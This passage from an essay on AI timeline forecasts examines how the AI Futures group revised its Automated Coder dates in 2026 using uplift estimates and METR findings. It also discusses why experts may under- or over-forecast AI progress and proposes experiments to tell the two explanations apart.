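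The group accepts much of this criticism. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and it adds a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026, assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and required an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and gives a date of May 2028.

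The required level matters less here, but the current level is uncertain. Kokotajlo treats the 1.04 from METR's follow-up trial with developers as a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. With the other two inputs unchanged, 1.04 gives spring 2030 and 4 gives September 2027. The group found it encouraging that its horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates. But the same people chose the judged inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent teams.

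The three authors also disagree with each other, although they have the same measurements. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

### The revision of November 2026

Three months later, the group changed its forecast again. METR had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of the simulation, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large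 by November. All the authors now expect an AI system that could replace an AI company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

The result that makes the August forecast look badly wrong is itself an expert judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the most important evidence removed from METR's published report, so outsiders can't check the estimate. If the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range, the August forecast was much less wrong than it looks.

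The group's record on more ordinary predictions is better documented. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later raised the figure to 75%, and in August the group put it at 70–90%. The 65% figure is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75% even in the original grading, so the grading itself involved some judgement.

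Forecasters have revised their predicted dates because of changes in method as well as new data. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier forecast had, even though METR's measured trend had not slowed. The group made the change largely because it now expected less help from AI before full automation.

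### Why experts expect too little

One explanation is that experts update too slowly. If forecasters used all the evidence they had, their revisions should be as likely to go in one direction as in the other. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes four surveys of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people got earlier each time, from 2061 to 2059, 2047 and then 2042. This is modest evidence, since three random revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time, and the surveys didn't question the same people each time. The wording of the question also changed the median far more than any of these revisions did. When the latest survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the median date was 2098.

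In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi applies the same explanation to people who had always expected fast progress. He argues that many of the November revisions made up for earlier failures to update, because AI companies had already been describing the acceleration. But he puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, and thinks some people are now overreacting.

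The other explanation is that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice, so experts are right not to change their long-range forecasts every time a score rises. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark-based estimates with data on real work inside AI companies. In the company data, AI systems reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam adds that the task length at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than those estimates would predict.

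Part of that gap may come from whose time each company counts. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code, and company staff presumably know their own projects. Dividing OpenAI's 33-fold gap by 10, a value within that range, leaves a factor of about 3. Familiarity with the code wouldn't explain the slow growth that Naam reports, unless staff gave AI harder work over time.

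These explanations mostly apply to different forecasts. The LEAP panel was asked to forecast a score on LiveCodeBench Pro, and its forecast was too low whether or not the score means much in practice. The possibility that benchmarks overstate AI's practical ability could explain this error only if the experts had judged how useful AI is at work and then guessed a score to match. It is a much better reason to forecast a late date for human-level AI.

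Forecasts of AI's practical effects have had mixed accuracy so far. The AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% ranges for revenue contained the result. Todd reports that most LEAP forecasts for the share of work tasks done with AI help were also too low, at 4% when the result was 5.7%. These errors suggest that forecasters were slow to update, because benchmarks that overstate AI's abilities should have made both sets of forecasts too high. However, most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

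To test the first explanation more directly, the Institute could show a random half of its panel the past scores with trend lines, then compare the two halves' forecasts under a proper scoring rule. If the trend lines made forecasts more accurate, experts had been neglecting evidence that was easy to find. To test the second explanation, the same experts would forecast both a benchmark score and a practical result for the same date. The practical result could be the share of AI patches that a project's maintainers would accept. If experts update slowly, both forecasts should be too low. If benchmarks overstate practical ability, the benchmark score should be higher than forecast, while the acceptance rate should be close to its forecast. The maintainers would need to judge a similar mix of work when the forecasts are made and on the date being forecast, or a change in the work could look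 like a change in the AI systems.
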